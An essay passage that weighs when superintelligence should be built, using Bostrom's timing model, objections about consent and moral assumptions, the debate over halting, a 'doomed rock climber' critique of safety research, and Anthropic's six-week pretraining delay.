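Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is how fast safety research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ is the death rate afterwards. If the logarithm is negative, the best time to launch is now. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is down to 19%. If it halves every year, the best wait is about four years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the best time is now, because waiting gains too little.

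The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would be about 200 million deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Even if superintelligence would end all death, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

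Bostrom's more complex models favour moving quickly until a capable system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the actual system. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads it as an argument for speeding up AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

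### Consent and the people left out

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a patient agrees to surgery, but nobody has asked eight billion people whether they want superintelligence developed. He also pointed out that the model counts years of healthy life but leaves out what people want, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, whereas concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He was examining what follows if only living people's interests count, and said he would not endorse that view as the whole truth.

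Defenders of rapid AI development can add that people dying of cancer haven't agreed to a delay either. But most people think exposing someone to a risk of death requires stronger justification than failing to rescue them, and a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation is likely to succeed.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper makes the problem worse by allowing the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. As one reader noticed, killing nearly 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement under the model. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, but hardly anyone would consider that outcome a success.

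The conclusion is also sensitive to small changes in the moral assumptions. Another reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the best wait from about nine years to about twenty, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Other readers objected that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, and that medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence. Either possibility would lower the break-even risk, the first by increasing L and the second by reducing B. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait.

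### Whether to halt

Michael Vermeer, whose team at RAND found that it would be very hard but not impossible for AI to cause human extinction, argues against a shutdown in Scientific American. He says a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. He argues that they do care, and that they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe.

His first claim is too strong. Forty extra years of life for everyone would be one of the greatest benefits in history, but someone who values future generations highly enough could still refuse a 1% risk to get it. Uncertainty about the risk doesn't settle the question either, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20% should act as if it were 10%.

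Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes the opposite position. Taken literally, the rule in the title sets the break-even risk at zero, whatever the benefits. It would forbid even an asteroid deflector that prevented more extinctions than it was likely to cause. Few people could follow this rule, since stopping can also carry some risk of extinction.

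The magazine is more persuasive when it asks why private companies should have this much power over the future. A company's leaders have more to gain from success than everyone else. Suppose success is worth 40 life-years to an ordinary person, but wealth and fame make it worth 160 to a founder. Both lose 40 if the attempt fails. The ordinary person should accept a risk of failure of up to 50%, and the founder up to 80%. This difference is a good reason not to let the founder decide alone, even if a particular risk is worth taking.

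Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which suggests that Congress should act. He considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he still objects that the companies keep building something they describe as so dangerous.

A halt also has to be possible. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026). If he is wrong, a country that halted alone would lose the benefits, and its people would still face most of the risk.

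### The doomed rock climber

Most people on both sides support research to make AI safer, since it lowers p without requiring anyone to give up B. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that such research might do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death.

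The version about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than destruction. If the choice is between a disaster certain to kill 10,000 people and a risk of one that kills all eight billion, the second option has fewer expected deaths only if safety measures get its probability below one in 800,000.

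Others would reject the second premise because people can limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures to limit damage can be valuable, but they doubt that these would work against a powerful enough system, and some damage, such as death, is impossible to undo.

A more promising reply is that later failures matter too. Withholding the chalk saves the climber only if the early fall persuades her to stop. If she tries again, she has a broken ankle and may still die later. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every new climb, but withholding the chalk would work only if people did it each time and the falls stayed small. The AI incidents of 2026 led to new precautions, but companies kept building more powerful systems.

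The argument also treats very different kinds of research alike. Training on human feedback, which Nielsen blames for fuelling the AI race, is a good example of chalk. A test that shows a company its new model is too dangerous to release is more like a warning that the rock above is loose. Cappelen and colleagues also note that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, their argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Once an AI system could kill everyone, making it more powerful can't make extinction any worse.

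### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, slowed down because of the risk. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay he presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

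The effect on the world's progress is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if superintelligence ended all death the moment it arrived, a three-day delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths. The delay would be worth those deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points.

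In Bostrom's model, it is better to pause later, once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Anthropic, for example, can't study a system it hasn't trained. But security has to improve before training, because a thief could steal the weights as soon as they exist.

Someone who accepts the Current Affairs rule would say that Anthropic should stop. The usual defence, which Jacob Coxon described when he resigned, is that a rival would move faster if Anthropic stopped. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 15% if Anthropic does. Anthropic then makes people safer by continuing, even if 15% is far more than they should accept. But this defence works only while the others keep going, so a company that relies on it should want governments to slow everyone down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asks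 for laws, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without arguing for it. That is a serious gap, because a company can't use AI's benefits to justify a risk without some estimate of how large those benefits are.

The delay also fits Cappelen and colleagues' description of chalk, because Anthropic was raising its safety standards in order to train the next generation of models. It would be more than chalk if the company were willing to leave the model untrained if the safety work fell short. "At least six weeks" allows for a longer delay, but Anthropic still planned to start training in January.
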